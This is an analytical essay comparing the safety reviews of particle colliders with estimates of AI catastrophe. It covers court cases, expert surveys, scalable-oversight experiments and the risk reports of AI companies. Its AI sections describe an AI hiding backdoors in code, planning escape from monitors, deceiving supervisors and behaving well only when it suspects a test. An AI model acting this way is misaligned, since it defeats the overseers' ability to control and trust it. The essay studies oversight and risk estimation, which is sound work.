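However, physicists did not need a stake in the colliders to understand the physics. Kent, Calogero and Plaga worked on neither machine, but they knew enough to find gaps in the published arguments. The laboratories could have appointed physicists like them. There were few, but a committee needs only four or five members.

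The specialists also worked under pressure to agree. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a much larger machine in Texas, after spending $2 billion on it. Its supporters partly blamed physicists who had criticised it in public. Johnson thinks particle physicists learned from this to stick together. He quotes a senior CERN physicist as saying in 2008 that most of the member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". Someone who believes this will find it hard to judge a safety question on safety alone, even with the best intentions.

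Ellis gave a talk at CERN in August 2008 to supply colleagues with "the ammunition" to convince others. He ended by saying that the best answer was to get the collider running, after which "we will know that LSAG was right" (LSAG was his review group). But a few weeks of safe running would have shown almost nothing, because a trapped black hole would grow so slowly. After the talk, an electrical fault wrecked part of the machine during tests and delayed the first collisions by more than a year.

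### The lawsuits

Opponents of the LHC tried courts in at least four places:

- **Switzerland.** A plaintiff sued CERN in Zurich in 2008. The court dismissed the case because CERN is an intergovernmental organisation, and its treaty with Switzerland protects it from legal process there.
- **Strasbourg.** An applicant asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order in a case against Austria, one of CERN's member states. The court refused at the end of August 2008 in a short email that gave no reasons.
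- **Germany.** The Zurich plaintiff also tried to make the German government use its position in CERN to keep the machine below full power. In February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint.
- **Hawaii.** Wagner, the writer of the 1999 letter, and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy, which had helped to pay for the collider.

The Hawaii plaintiffs had no lawyer. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires the government to study the environmental effects of its major actions before taking them. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in 2008 because American money and participation did not make the LHC a major federal project under that law. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics. The federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010. It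 held that a speculative fear is not an injury that entitles someone to sue, and that the government did not control CERN, so its failure to write a study could not have caused the danger.

A win in the Hawaii lawsuit would not have stopped the collider permanently, because the law requires a study but doesn't require it to find the collider safe. The German case could not have achieved much by itself either, because Germany had only one of the twenty votes on CERN's council, which decided most matters by simple majority.

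None of these courts weighed the physics. The German court came closest when it found that the plaintiff had not coherently explained how the disaster could happen, and that a general distrust of physical laws was not enough. That was a judgement on the complaint, and the court did not compare the plaintiff's experts with CERN's.

An American suit against RHIC would have met different obstacles, because the federal government owned the laboratory. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, explains that people can't sue the US government unless it has agreed to be sued, and its existing agreements do not fit this case. One law lets people sue for negligence, but only for money after the damage has happened, and not when an official was using discretion. The main law on how agencies behave covers in detail the rules they make for others, but barely covers their own experiments.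 Congress passed both laws in 1946, before large government laboratories were common.

The agencies therefore decide for themselves how much danger their experiments may pose. Johnson notes that the Environmental Protection Agency often steps in when a private company's product or activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. By contrast, the Department of Energy started RHIC after a review whose weakest stated bound on the chance of destroying the Earth was about one in 10,000. He adds that by 2016 the laboratory had upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

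### Judging the assurances instead of the physics

In his 2009 article, Johnson asks how a judge could decide such a case if it ever got past these obstacles. The plaintiffs would want a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the machine until a full trial. Under one common American test, they would have to raise "serious questions" and show that they would suffer much more without the order than the other side would with it. The end of the world always outweighs a delayed experiment, so the ruling would depend on whether the questions are serious.

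He finds support in a 1946 American appeal decision about a coal mine that might cause a landslide onto a railway line. The lower court had refused to stop the mining because a slide was unlikely to hit a train. The appeal court reversed that ruling, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

The usual rules for expert evidence are little help in collider cases. Judges ask whether a theory can be tested, but a test that confirmed the danger would cause the catastrophe. They also ask whether scientists generally accept the theory, but here the scientists who accept it are the people whose conduct is in dispute. A judge might also have as little as ten days before the hearing, which is too little time to learn particle physics.

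Johnson proposes that judges leave the physics alone and ask how likely it is that the assurances are wrong. He suggests four lines of inquiry:

- **The theory.** How new is it, and are physicists still publishing papers that dispute it? He lists the arguments that physicists gave against a black-hole disaster in 1999, 2003 and 2008, and notes that new theory undermined each of the first two within about two years.
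- **The work.** How many assumptions does it need, and how good are the data? Five of the eight white dwarfs in the 2008 argument came from a single paper, whose writers could not have known that anyone would use it to judge the safety of a machine.
- **The group.** Do people inside it feel free to raise doubts? CERN physicists called the critics "nuts" and "crazy people". A judge could demand internal documents and question witnesses about this.
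- **Personal interest.** Who pays the reviewers, and what would happen to their careers if they found a danger?

He compared this to the inquiry into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam that hit the wing. Courts often have to judge whether people were careless, loyal or self-interested. He called his initial results "unpromising for CERN", though he thought a disaster unlikely and took no position on whether a judge should stop the machine.

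The list of changing assurances is his most useful evidence, because a judge can check it without any physics. But he overstates it by marking the 2003 argument from evaporation as abandoned, when CERN's policy committee described the 2008 work as adding to the existing arguments.

### The case against judicial review

Johnson acknowledges that if judges stopped every project they could not understand, anyone could halt any sufficiently complicated research by describing a catastrophe. But he thinks it would be just as bad for courts always to decline, because then no one could challenge a scientific community's judgement of its own safety.

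His four inquiries only partly solve this. They help to estimate P(not A), the chance that an assurance is wrong, but not P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if it is. Even a telescope would do badly on them, because any project at the frontier of physics relies on recent theory, uses many assumptions and employs people who want it to succeed. A judge would still need to assess the physics to tell a plausible danger from an imaginary one.

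Physicists who responded to criticism by finding a better argument could also look worse in court than physicists who never revised anything. If any doubt they admitted might become evidence for an injunction, careful reviewers would have a reason to leave their doubts out. Yudkowsky described this fear of candour.

Judges would make mistakes about the science even while trying to avoid scientific questions. Johnson presents his own understanding as a measure of what a judge could learn, and he had far more time than a judge would. Yet he accuses CERN's policy committee of misdescribing Giddings and Mangano's work. He says they never relied on the Sun, but they did for black holes with an electric charge. In a hearing, his mistaken accusation could have counted as proof that CERN exaggerated.

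The comparison with *Columbia* is also weaker than it looks. Those investigators knew that the shuttle had broken up and worked backwards to the habits that allowed the accident. A judge looking at CERN in 2008 would have seen loyalty and confidence whether or not the collider was dangerous.

Gillmor thought elected governments were better placed to decide. They had the power, since Congress had stopped the Texas machine and CERN's members controlled its budget. Johnson replies that politicians struggle to take a danger seriously when it sounds like science fiction. He would let ordinary judges review an agency's risky experiments without deferring to the agency's opinion, because its scientists have too much invested in the experiments.

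A court could avoid some of these difficulties by ordering a better review instead of ruling on the danger. It could require reviewers whom the laboratory did not choose, a published report and time for critics to respond. The Hawaii plaintiffs asked for something similar when they demanded an environmental study. But the court would still need authority over the laboratory. CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France oblige it only to arrange some way of settling private disputes, such as arbitration, and as of 2009 nobody appeared to have asked for this.

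## What estimates of AI catastrophe rest on

Ord thought the LHC's safety reviews were inadequate, but he still put the chance of a disaster at no more than one in 10,000. Many people who study AI put the chance that it will cause human extinction, or something equally permanent, at 1 per cent or more. These estimates rest on very different evidence, so the gap between them doesn't show that AI is a hundred times more dangerous than the collider was.

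Most estimates of AI catastrophe concern systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most mental work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them.

### Asking people for a number

The most common way to estimate the risk is to survey experts. AI Impacts reports a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance of an outcome such as human extinction. The range reflects the wording of the question. In a larger round in 2023, researchers asked whether advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment gave a median of 5 per cent. Those asked whether human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome gave a median of 10 per cent.

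Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. The researchers probably had no settled number in mind and responded to whichever danger the question described. A factor of two is small compared with other disagreements about AI, but it shows that the answers relied little on calculation.

Forecasting panels ask people with a record of accurate predictions for estimates and give them time to debate the question. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster" (someone with an exceptional record on ordinary political and economic questions) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

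Individuals have given a much wider range of answers. AI Impacts collected several of the answers in the table below. Dario Amodei's figure is the one *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) attributes to him, although a 2023 account gives his range as 10 to 25 per cent. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, gave his figure in *Superintelligence*, a debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

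| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | A powerful AI built with current techniques kills everybody | "Roughly certain" |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | Extinction from AI | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | Powerful AI escapes human control | 10–20% |
| Two researchers who call themselves AI optimists | Catastrophic AI takeover | About 1% |
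| Dean Ball | "Doom" | 0.01% |

The highest figure is about 10,000 times the lowest, partly because the estimates are for different events. People could lose control of an AI without dying out, and Yudkowsky's answer assumes that somebody builds a powerful system with today's methods. But the difference between extinction and takeover can't account for a factor of 10,000.

Some of these numbers were also given with little thought. Ball later wrote that he had made up his 0.01 per cent on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Engels and colleagues count the computer scientist Alan Turing among those who gave a high estimate, but he gives no probability in the 1951 passage that AI Impacts quotes. He says there that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

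### Reasoning from comparable cases

A more systematic approach is to find a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to suggest how often something happens. Insurers, for example, price a new driver's policy by looking at other new drivers. There are no past cases of AGI being built, so researchers use looser comparisons, such as the effect of human intelligence on other species, the behaviour of corporations, or the record of today's most advanced AI systems.

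Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, found that several such comparisons gave a probability of extinction from AGI by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six. Different ways of averaging them gave about 0.03 to 4 per cent. The chance that AGI would come to control the resources people now control was higher, between 5 and 60 per cent. He concluded that there was reason for concern that did not depend on speculation, but that most of the comparisons did not support a probability of extinction above 50 per cent.

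His highest extinction figure is about 1,700 times his lowest. Similarly, the bounds on the risk from strangelets at RHIC varied by a factor of half a million, depending on which natural collisions the reviewers thought similar enough to the collider's. The reviewers could at least use nuclear physics to explain why iron might or might not behave like gold. Nobody has a comparable theory for deciding whether a superintelligence would behave more like a corporation or a new species.

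### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, the physicist who worked with Bostrom on the selection effect, wanted AI companies to calculate the risk as the Manhattan Project physicists had. Engels and colleagues, an MIT group that includes Tegmark, proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control.

The name refers to Compton's limit before Trinity, which later accounts report inconsistently. Engels and colleagues give it as 3×10⁻⁵, ten times the figure in Buck's article. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives one in three million, the same mistake Horgan made.

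The paper measures how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. Engels and colleagues call the supervisor the Guard and the stronger AI, which tries to deceive it or break free, the Houdini. They made language models play both roles against each other in four games:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to work out which sixth player is secretly killing them, and vote to remove that player.
- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who cannot see the source text picks one.
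- **Backdoor Code.** One model hides a flaw in a computer program, and the other has to notice it.
- **Wargames.** An AI at a fictional company plans its escape while a monitor plans to contain it. A third model narrates what happens each month and decides who wins.

They then gave each model a score in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

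1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Houdini that is 400 points ahead therefore wins ten games for every one the Guard wins. To predict games between models that nobody has built, Engels and colleagues compared these scores with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a player has enough general ability to play at all, then rises in a straight line as that ability increases, and levels off once no better play is possible.

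"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tests its model of how game scores change with general ability on a simple counting game in which the player who says "21" wins. The scores followed the expected shape. In Mafia and Wargames, Guards (the overseers) improved faster than Houdinis (the AIs trying to evade them) as general ability rose, but in Backdoor Code the Houdinis improved faster. In Debate the Houdinis hardly improved at all.

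### Why a chain of supervisors might help

People hope to control a superintelligence in stages. A trusted AI would supervise one slightly stronger than itself, which would then be trusted to supervise the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the plan's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Suppose a game gives the Guard an even chance against a Houdini 400 points more capable in general, so direct supervision succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With an intermediate AI halfway between them, each of the two stages succeeds about 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed about 58 per cent of the time. With two intermediates, the figure falls to about 56 per cent, because the extra stage adds more risk than it removes.

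If the game favours neither side, supervising through a chain lowers the chance of success. Direct supervision of a Houdini 400 Elo points ahead succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and adding one intermediate supervisor reduces that to 6 per cent.

Engels and colleagues used the scores from their experiments to choose the best number of stages for each game. This table gives the results for a 400-point gap. The figures for Mafia and Backdoor Code come from the conference abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

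| Game | Supervision succeeds | Supervision fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Debate looks like the safest option, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

### What the 90 per cent assumes

In May 2025 Tegmark told The Guardian that he had done calculations like Compton's and found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The article does not explain the calculation. The figure most likely comes from the paper's failure rates, which are close to 90 per cent in three of the four games.

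Each step from those failure rates to a probability of catastrophe requires an assumption:

- **The AI tries to escape.** The Houdini does so because the experimenters told it to. The results therefore give the chance that supervision fails if the AI is hostile, and a full estimate would have to multiply this by the chance that it is.
- **The gap is 400 points.** In a game that favours neither side, a gap of 400 points produces a failure rate of 91 per cent by definition. With a smaller gap the rate would be lower, and with a gap of about 1,000 points supervision would almost never succeed. Nobody knows how far ahead a superintelligence would be on this scale, or whether the scale would still make sense.
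- **The trends continue.** The models in the online summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* range from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of 274 points. A system 400 points above any of them lies outside the range that the experiments covered.
- **The games resemble real supervision.** Companies can also restrict what an AI has access to, inspect its internal workings or switch it off. The outcome in Wargames depends on the judgement of a small language model about a story.
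- **One failure is permanent.** If people could recover from a failure, as they usually do with computer break-ins, the probability of a catastrophe would be lower than the probability that supervision fails.

The errors could be in either direction. Engels and colleagues point out that mistakes at one stage of a chain might make mistakes at the next more likely, and that models trained to deceive might do it better than models following a prompt. They write that their framework could serve as an estimate of the Compton constant once researchers have tried it in more realistic settings, but they do not claim to have measured the constant and call their work a first small step.

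If companies repeatedly have to control new systems, the total risk depends on the number of attempts as well as the chance of failure on each one. With a 1 per cent chance of permanent failure each time, people would have about an even chance of keeping control through 69 attempts. With a 90 per cent chance, they would probably lose control the first time.

Tegmark's 90 per cent is therefore better read as the risk if several unfavourable assumptions all hold. Readers could similarly mistake the 10⁻⁴⁰ in the LHC debate for the chance of disaster, when it was the chance that a star would survive if the collider were dangerous. Tegmark's later estimate, in the debate on The Cognitive Revolution, also assumed that the United States would continue to have no AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.

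### What the physicists had

The 1946 ignition report and the collider reviews could each draw on at least one strong kind of evidence that AI researchers lack.

| Kind of evidence | Igniting the air | The colliders | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A settled theory | Nuclear reactions and radiation | Particle physics, though incomplete for black holes | No agreed theory of how a more capable system will behave |
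| A natural experiment | Stars, as a rough check | Cosmic rays, the Moon and old stars | None involving an intelligence greater than ours |
| A worst case with a limit | Every pair of nuclei that touch fuse, and the air still cools | Black holes never evaporate, and old stars still survive | The worst case is the catastrophe itself |

The most important gap in estimates of AI catastrophe may be that they have no bounded worst case. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't need to know how readily nitrogen fuses, because they could assume the most dangerous value and show that the air would still cool. Giddings and Mangano took the same approach, assuming that black holes would grow as fast as possible.

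If we assume that an AI system is far more capable than its supervisors, hostile and free to act, catastrophe is close to certain. But assuming these conditions doesn't show how likely they are. To justify a lower estimate, an analyst has to argue that the conditions will not all hold, and experts disagree about whether they will.

The physical facts about the bomb also did not depend on anyone's decisions, whereas the risk from AI depends on what people build and how carefully. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore give very different probabilities if they expect companies and governments to behave differently. Ball, for instance, suspects that the leading companies would not release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government.

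The biologists of the 1970s are probably a closer precedent for AI than the physicists. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to halt some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might produce dangerous germs. The biologists had no theory that could settle the question and almost no data. According to AI Impacts, researchers respected the halt even though they disagreed about the danger.

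In 1975, a conference at Asilomar, California, let most of the work resume under strict rules but kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments. Biologists gradually relaxed the rules as experiments proved safe. Berg said in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible because they "had no data as a basis for deciding".

An accident with altered bacteria could have been small enough to learn from, and safe experience with one kind of bacterium was good evidence about similar kinds. AI developers can also learn from weaker systems first, but safe experience with a weak AI is much less informative about an AI that can deceive its testers.

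### Two versions of the Trinity story

People use the Trinity test to support opposite conclusions about AI. In July 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented on "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter about the speed of AI development. He thought American laboratories could coordinate with each other, but feared a race with China. He compared that race to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, he wrote, thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere "but chose to run a test detonation anyways". He expected competition to make AI developers take far too much risk as well.

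One reply to Zhao was that the scientists had not gambled. Teller raised the possibility, his colleagues worked out that it could not happen, and the project continued because they were reasonably certain. The feared reaction also involved nitrogen, not oxygen. On this account, the physicists are an example of how to handle such a danger, and Teller's name on the 1946 report shows that he accepted his colleagues' conclusion.

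The reply is closer to the history than Zhao's version, because Bethe did the first calculation three years before the test. But that early work relied on theory and long extrapolations, and hardly anyone outside the physicists' group could have checked it.

Zhao's worry about a race doesn't depend on the ignition story, because rivalry can make people accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. But his comparison makes AI look better than it should, because the physicists had an answer before they went ahead and nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

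Tegmark treats the same history as a model to follow. He told the Guardian that companies had to calculate a percentage, not just say they "feel good about it". He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, this would create the political will for international rules. His proposal assumes that the calculation is possible. Several companies could also agree because they made the same assumptions, like the four engineering reviews that missed the fault in the LHC's magnets.

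### How low the bar should be

The philosopher Huw Price thinks we can decide whether to take the danger seriously without agreeing on its probability. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today. He saw no reason to choose between the two concerns.

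He used commercial aviation as a benchmark. Airlines fly about 100,000 flights a day and have roughly three serious accidents a year, which he rounded to one accident per 10 million flights. He suggested that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the whole species.

Price's limit of one chance in 10 million is lenient by Kent's standards. With eight billion people at risk, it amounts to 800 expected deaths, and Kent guessed that the public would not accept a collider that was certain to kill more than about ten. Even so, the 0.01 per cent given by Ball, the sceptic in that debate, is 1,000 times higher than Price's limit and too large to dismiss, whether or not he meant it seriously.

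On this view, people who want to set the danger aside bear the heavier burden of proof. Price compares this to criminal trials, where the prosecution has the harder task because convicting an innocent person is so bad. He asks whether people who dismiss the risk have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong. Ord and colleagues put the same question to CERN.

Price considers two objections:

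- **There are no objective probabilities for AI.** He replies that there were few for the space shuttle either. After the *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers aimed for a failure rate of one in 100,000 while engineers estimated about one in 100. People often have to work with rough expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice.
- **If tiny probabilities matter, anyone can stop anything by describing a large enough disaster.** Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price accepts the point in general and says we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny.

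His first reply is weaker than it looks. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, including *Challenger*, so the record eventually showed that the engineers were nearly right. The engineers had also tested the parts that failed. AI researchers will never have such a record for extinction, and they can't test a superintelligence before someone builds it.

We can also use the principle to decide when to pay attention, but not what to do next. Almost every published estimate is above Price's limit, so the limit can't help us choose between a moratorium, stricter testing and more research. Few people have proposed a limit for that decision. Aaronson wrote that he might accept a risk as high as 2 per cent if AI would answer all of humanity's greatest questions. That is 200,000 times Price's limit, and AI Impacts calculates that it amounts to about 160 million expected deaths.

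### Too unreliable for policy?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments basing decisions on these probabilities, but do not claim to know that the risk is small.

They distinguish three ways to estimate a probability: counting how often something happened in similar cases, deriving it from a theory, and relying on personal judgement. They argue that AI extinction has no suitable group of similar cases and no adequate theory, so the published figures are judgements that look more precise than they are. Freitas Groff's comparisons support the point about similar cases, since the choice of comparison changed the answer by a factor of a thousand.

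Forecasters reply that some people reliably make better judgements than others, and that tournaments identify those people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a good record on ordinary questions does not show skill at judging very rare events. Forecasting contests commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, someone who forecasts 1 per cent will almost certainly score 0.0001, and someone who forecasts one in a million will almost certainly score very close to 0. The first forecast is 10,000 times too high, but the difference in scores is too small to notice.

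Critics suspect that estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. This may be true of some surveys, but people whose careers depend on AI have a reason to underestimate the risk. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible, instead of basing policy on a probability. This is sensible where such policies exist, as with better security at AI companies. The approach is less useful for expensive measures such as a long halt to development, which would make sense at a 10 per cent risk of extinction and very little sense at one in a billion. A government that rejects a halt has implicitly decided that the risk is low enough for development to continue, even if it never states a probability.

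The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they require different levels of precision. Posner's cost-benefit analysis of RHIC needed a fairly exact probability, and his answer changed whenever the inputs did. A similar analysis for AI would be worthless, because the inputs range over a factor of 10,000. Price only needs to know whether the risk is clearly below one in 10 million. Unreliable judgements can't establish that it is, so the burden stays where he puts it.

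### Doubting the high estimates

Ord and colleagues' formula is best known as a warning about tiny probability estimates, but it also applies to an estimate of 90 per cent. Finding a flaw in an argument that the LHC is safe, or that AI will cause a catastrophe, doesn't prove the opposite.

This table starts with an argument that the risk is 90 per cent, and assumes a risk of 1 or 10 per cent if the argument is wrong.

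| Chance that the argument is sound | Total risk, if 1% otherwise | Total risk, if 10% otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 82% |
| 50% | 46% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 2% | 11% |

In the AI case, doubt mostly lowers the estimate, and there should be considerable doubt about the calculation behind the Compton constant. It relies on the theory that one number for general ability predicts skill at deception and supervision, which has been tested only a few times. Its model leaves out whether the AI is hostile and whether people could recover. The arithmetic is probably the soundest part, as it was for the colliders.

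But the table also shows that general scepticism about the argument still leaves a high risk. Someone who thinks the argument has only one chance in ten of being right should still put the risk at 9 per cent or more. To get below Price's limit, the chance that the argument is sound would have to be less than about one in nine million, and the risk if it is wrong would have to be tiny too. Pointing out that the games are simple is not enough to justify that much confidence.

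The formula raises low estimates for AI much as it did for the colliders. Suppose Ball had a careful argument for his 0.01 per cent, but it had a one in ten chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 5 per cent if it was. The total would be about 0.5 per cent, 50 times his figure. Allowing for such errors brings the low and high estimates closer together, but both remain far above the probabilities the physicists claimed. An estimate that low would need a separate argument that a particular AI system is safe, with very little chance of a mistake in it.

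## AI developers' safety reports as go-ahead decisions

AI companies already publish arguments that particular systems are safe, several times a year. A company sets out its evidence around the time it releases a model and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, much as Brookhaven and CERN did before they switched on their colliders. The arguments appear in three kinds of document:

- A system card describes one model: how the company tested it, which safeguards it added and why it released it.
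- A risk report covers all of a company's models at a certain date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, plans one every three to six months, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter commentary on the company's safety rules.
- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used them.

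*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release. OpenAI's "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" (September 2026) also addresses the development stage.

The stage matters because a company's own staff use a model before any customer does. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that a misaligned model was more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. A collider is switched on at a single moment, but an AI model's riskier period may start well before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the company's released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

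### What "very low" and "low" rest on

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic worries about one that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that can act on its own and hide some of what it does. Such a system might irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because it had already given that rating to Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, and found nothing newly worrying in Opus 5's behaviour. What it saw of the model's ability to act covertly did not lower its confidence. It also cited its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April document about another model, Claude Mythos Preview.

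Rating models by comparison saves work, but any mistake in the April argument carries over to every model whose rating depends on it. The RHIC reviewers faced a similar problem when they used iron collisions to argue that gold collisions were safe.

Anthropic had tried this kind of rating the year before in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a very low but "not fully negligible" risk. The company used nearly the same words about Claude Opus 4.6, then changed its wording in August 2026.

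| Anthropic document | Date | Rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on released models | October 2025 | Very low, not fully negligible |
| Report on Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | Very low, not negligible |
| Update on Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| System card for Opus 5 | July 2026 | Very low |
| Risk report on all models | August 2026 | Low |
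| System card for Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Low |

Readers can't tell from these words how far the estimate rose in August. It might have doubled or grown a hundredfold. The rating of "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came from the August report.

That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), contains the fullest argument, and it has the shape of a safety case. Eight claims support the rating:

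- Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about does little expected harm.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Severe unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations does little expected harm.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that appears only in some situations.
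- Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unnoticed misalignment of the pervasive kind.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
- The risk that somebody has deliberately engineered a misaligned model is low.

The safeguards are only somewhat likely to work against pervasive, unnoticed misalignment, so the report relies mostly on its claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, there is a 0.4 per cent chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to stop it. To bring the risk of catastrophe down to 10⁻⁴, the chance that the model would then cause one must be at most one in 40. A reader who takes the same words to mean 5 per cent and 50 per cent would get 2.5 per cent, about six times higher than 0.4 per cent.

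Anthropic bases its judgement that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence, each of which it says supports a weaker claim. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and gives the same rating based on its alignment tests. Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, and a review of how the company trained these particular models, each lead it to say "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four lines can support the stronger claim if their errors are unrelated. For example, if they would miss the problem 10, 10, 30 and 30 per cent of the time, all four would miss it about once in 1,100 cases. If one blind spot affects all of them, they could all miss it in as many as one in ten cases.

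Anthropic's list of limitations says that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Models that behave well whenever they suspect a test would leave a good record in both past and current testing. This resembles a selection effect, because the record would look the same whether or not the models were safe.

### Plenty of numbers, none of them a probability

Anthropic's system cards contain hundreds of figures on what a model can do or how often it misbehaves in tests. The company then forms a judgement, but does not give a probability of catastrophe in its ratings.

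In biology, for example, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 5 could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to design a new kind of weapon. On automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered more dangerous in this field. The company still judged Opus 5 weaker, partly because of the models' results on a harmless 24-hour protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its one attempt. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts and delivered 17 designs in one and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

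Three runs are thin evidence, as Anthropic partly acknowledges by noting that it has not repeated the experiment at scale. The weakness is also a habit that better instructions or a little more training might remove. For known weapons, Anthropic assumes the worst, as the 1946 ignition report did, and applies safeguards without being sure that its models are dangerous. It can't do the same for every threat, because assuming the worst about a model's aims would rule out releasing it.

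Anthropic's test for AI research includes a numerical threshold. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 stayed below it because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress and the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. But this threshold also measures capability, not how likely a catastrophe is above or below it.

### What the argument-failure formula does to a figure of 10⁻⁴

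Suppose a developer did report a number, and that it was one in 10,000 for a new model. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument behind the number is wrong, and a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is. The formula from *Probing the Improbable* adds the risk if the argument is sound to the risk if it is not:

P(X) = 10⁻⁴ × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 1.1×10⁻³

The total is eleven times the reported figure, and more than 90 per cent of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the developer did more tests and lowered its estimate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, the total would fall only from 1.1×10⁻³ to 1.0×10⁻³. If outside reviewers lowered the chance of a flaw in the argument from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the total would fall to 3×10⁻⁴.

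All three inputs are illustrative, and the 2 per cent matters most. It is below the median that AI researchers give in surveys, but someone who shares Dean Ball's view that the danger is about 0.01 per cent would use that figure instead. The total would then still be 10⁻⁴, and a flaw in the argument would hardly matter. So critics and sceptics could agree about the quality of a safety report and still disagree tenfold about the risk, because they differ over how likely a catastrophe is if the report is wrong.

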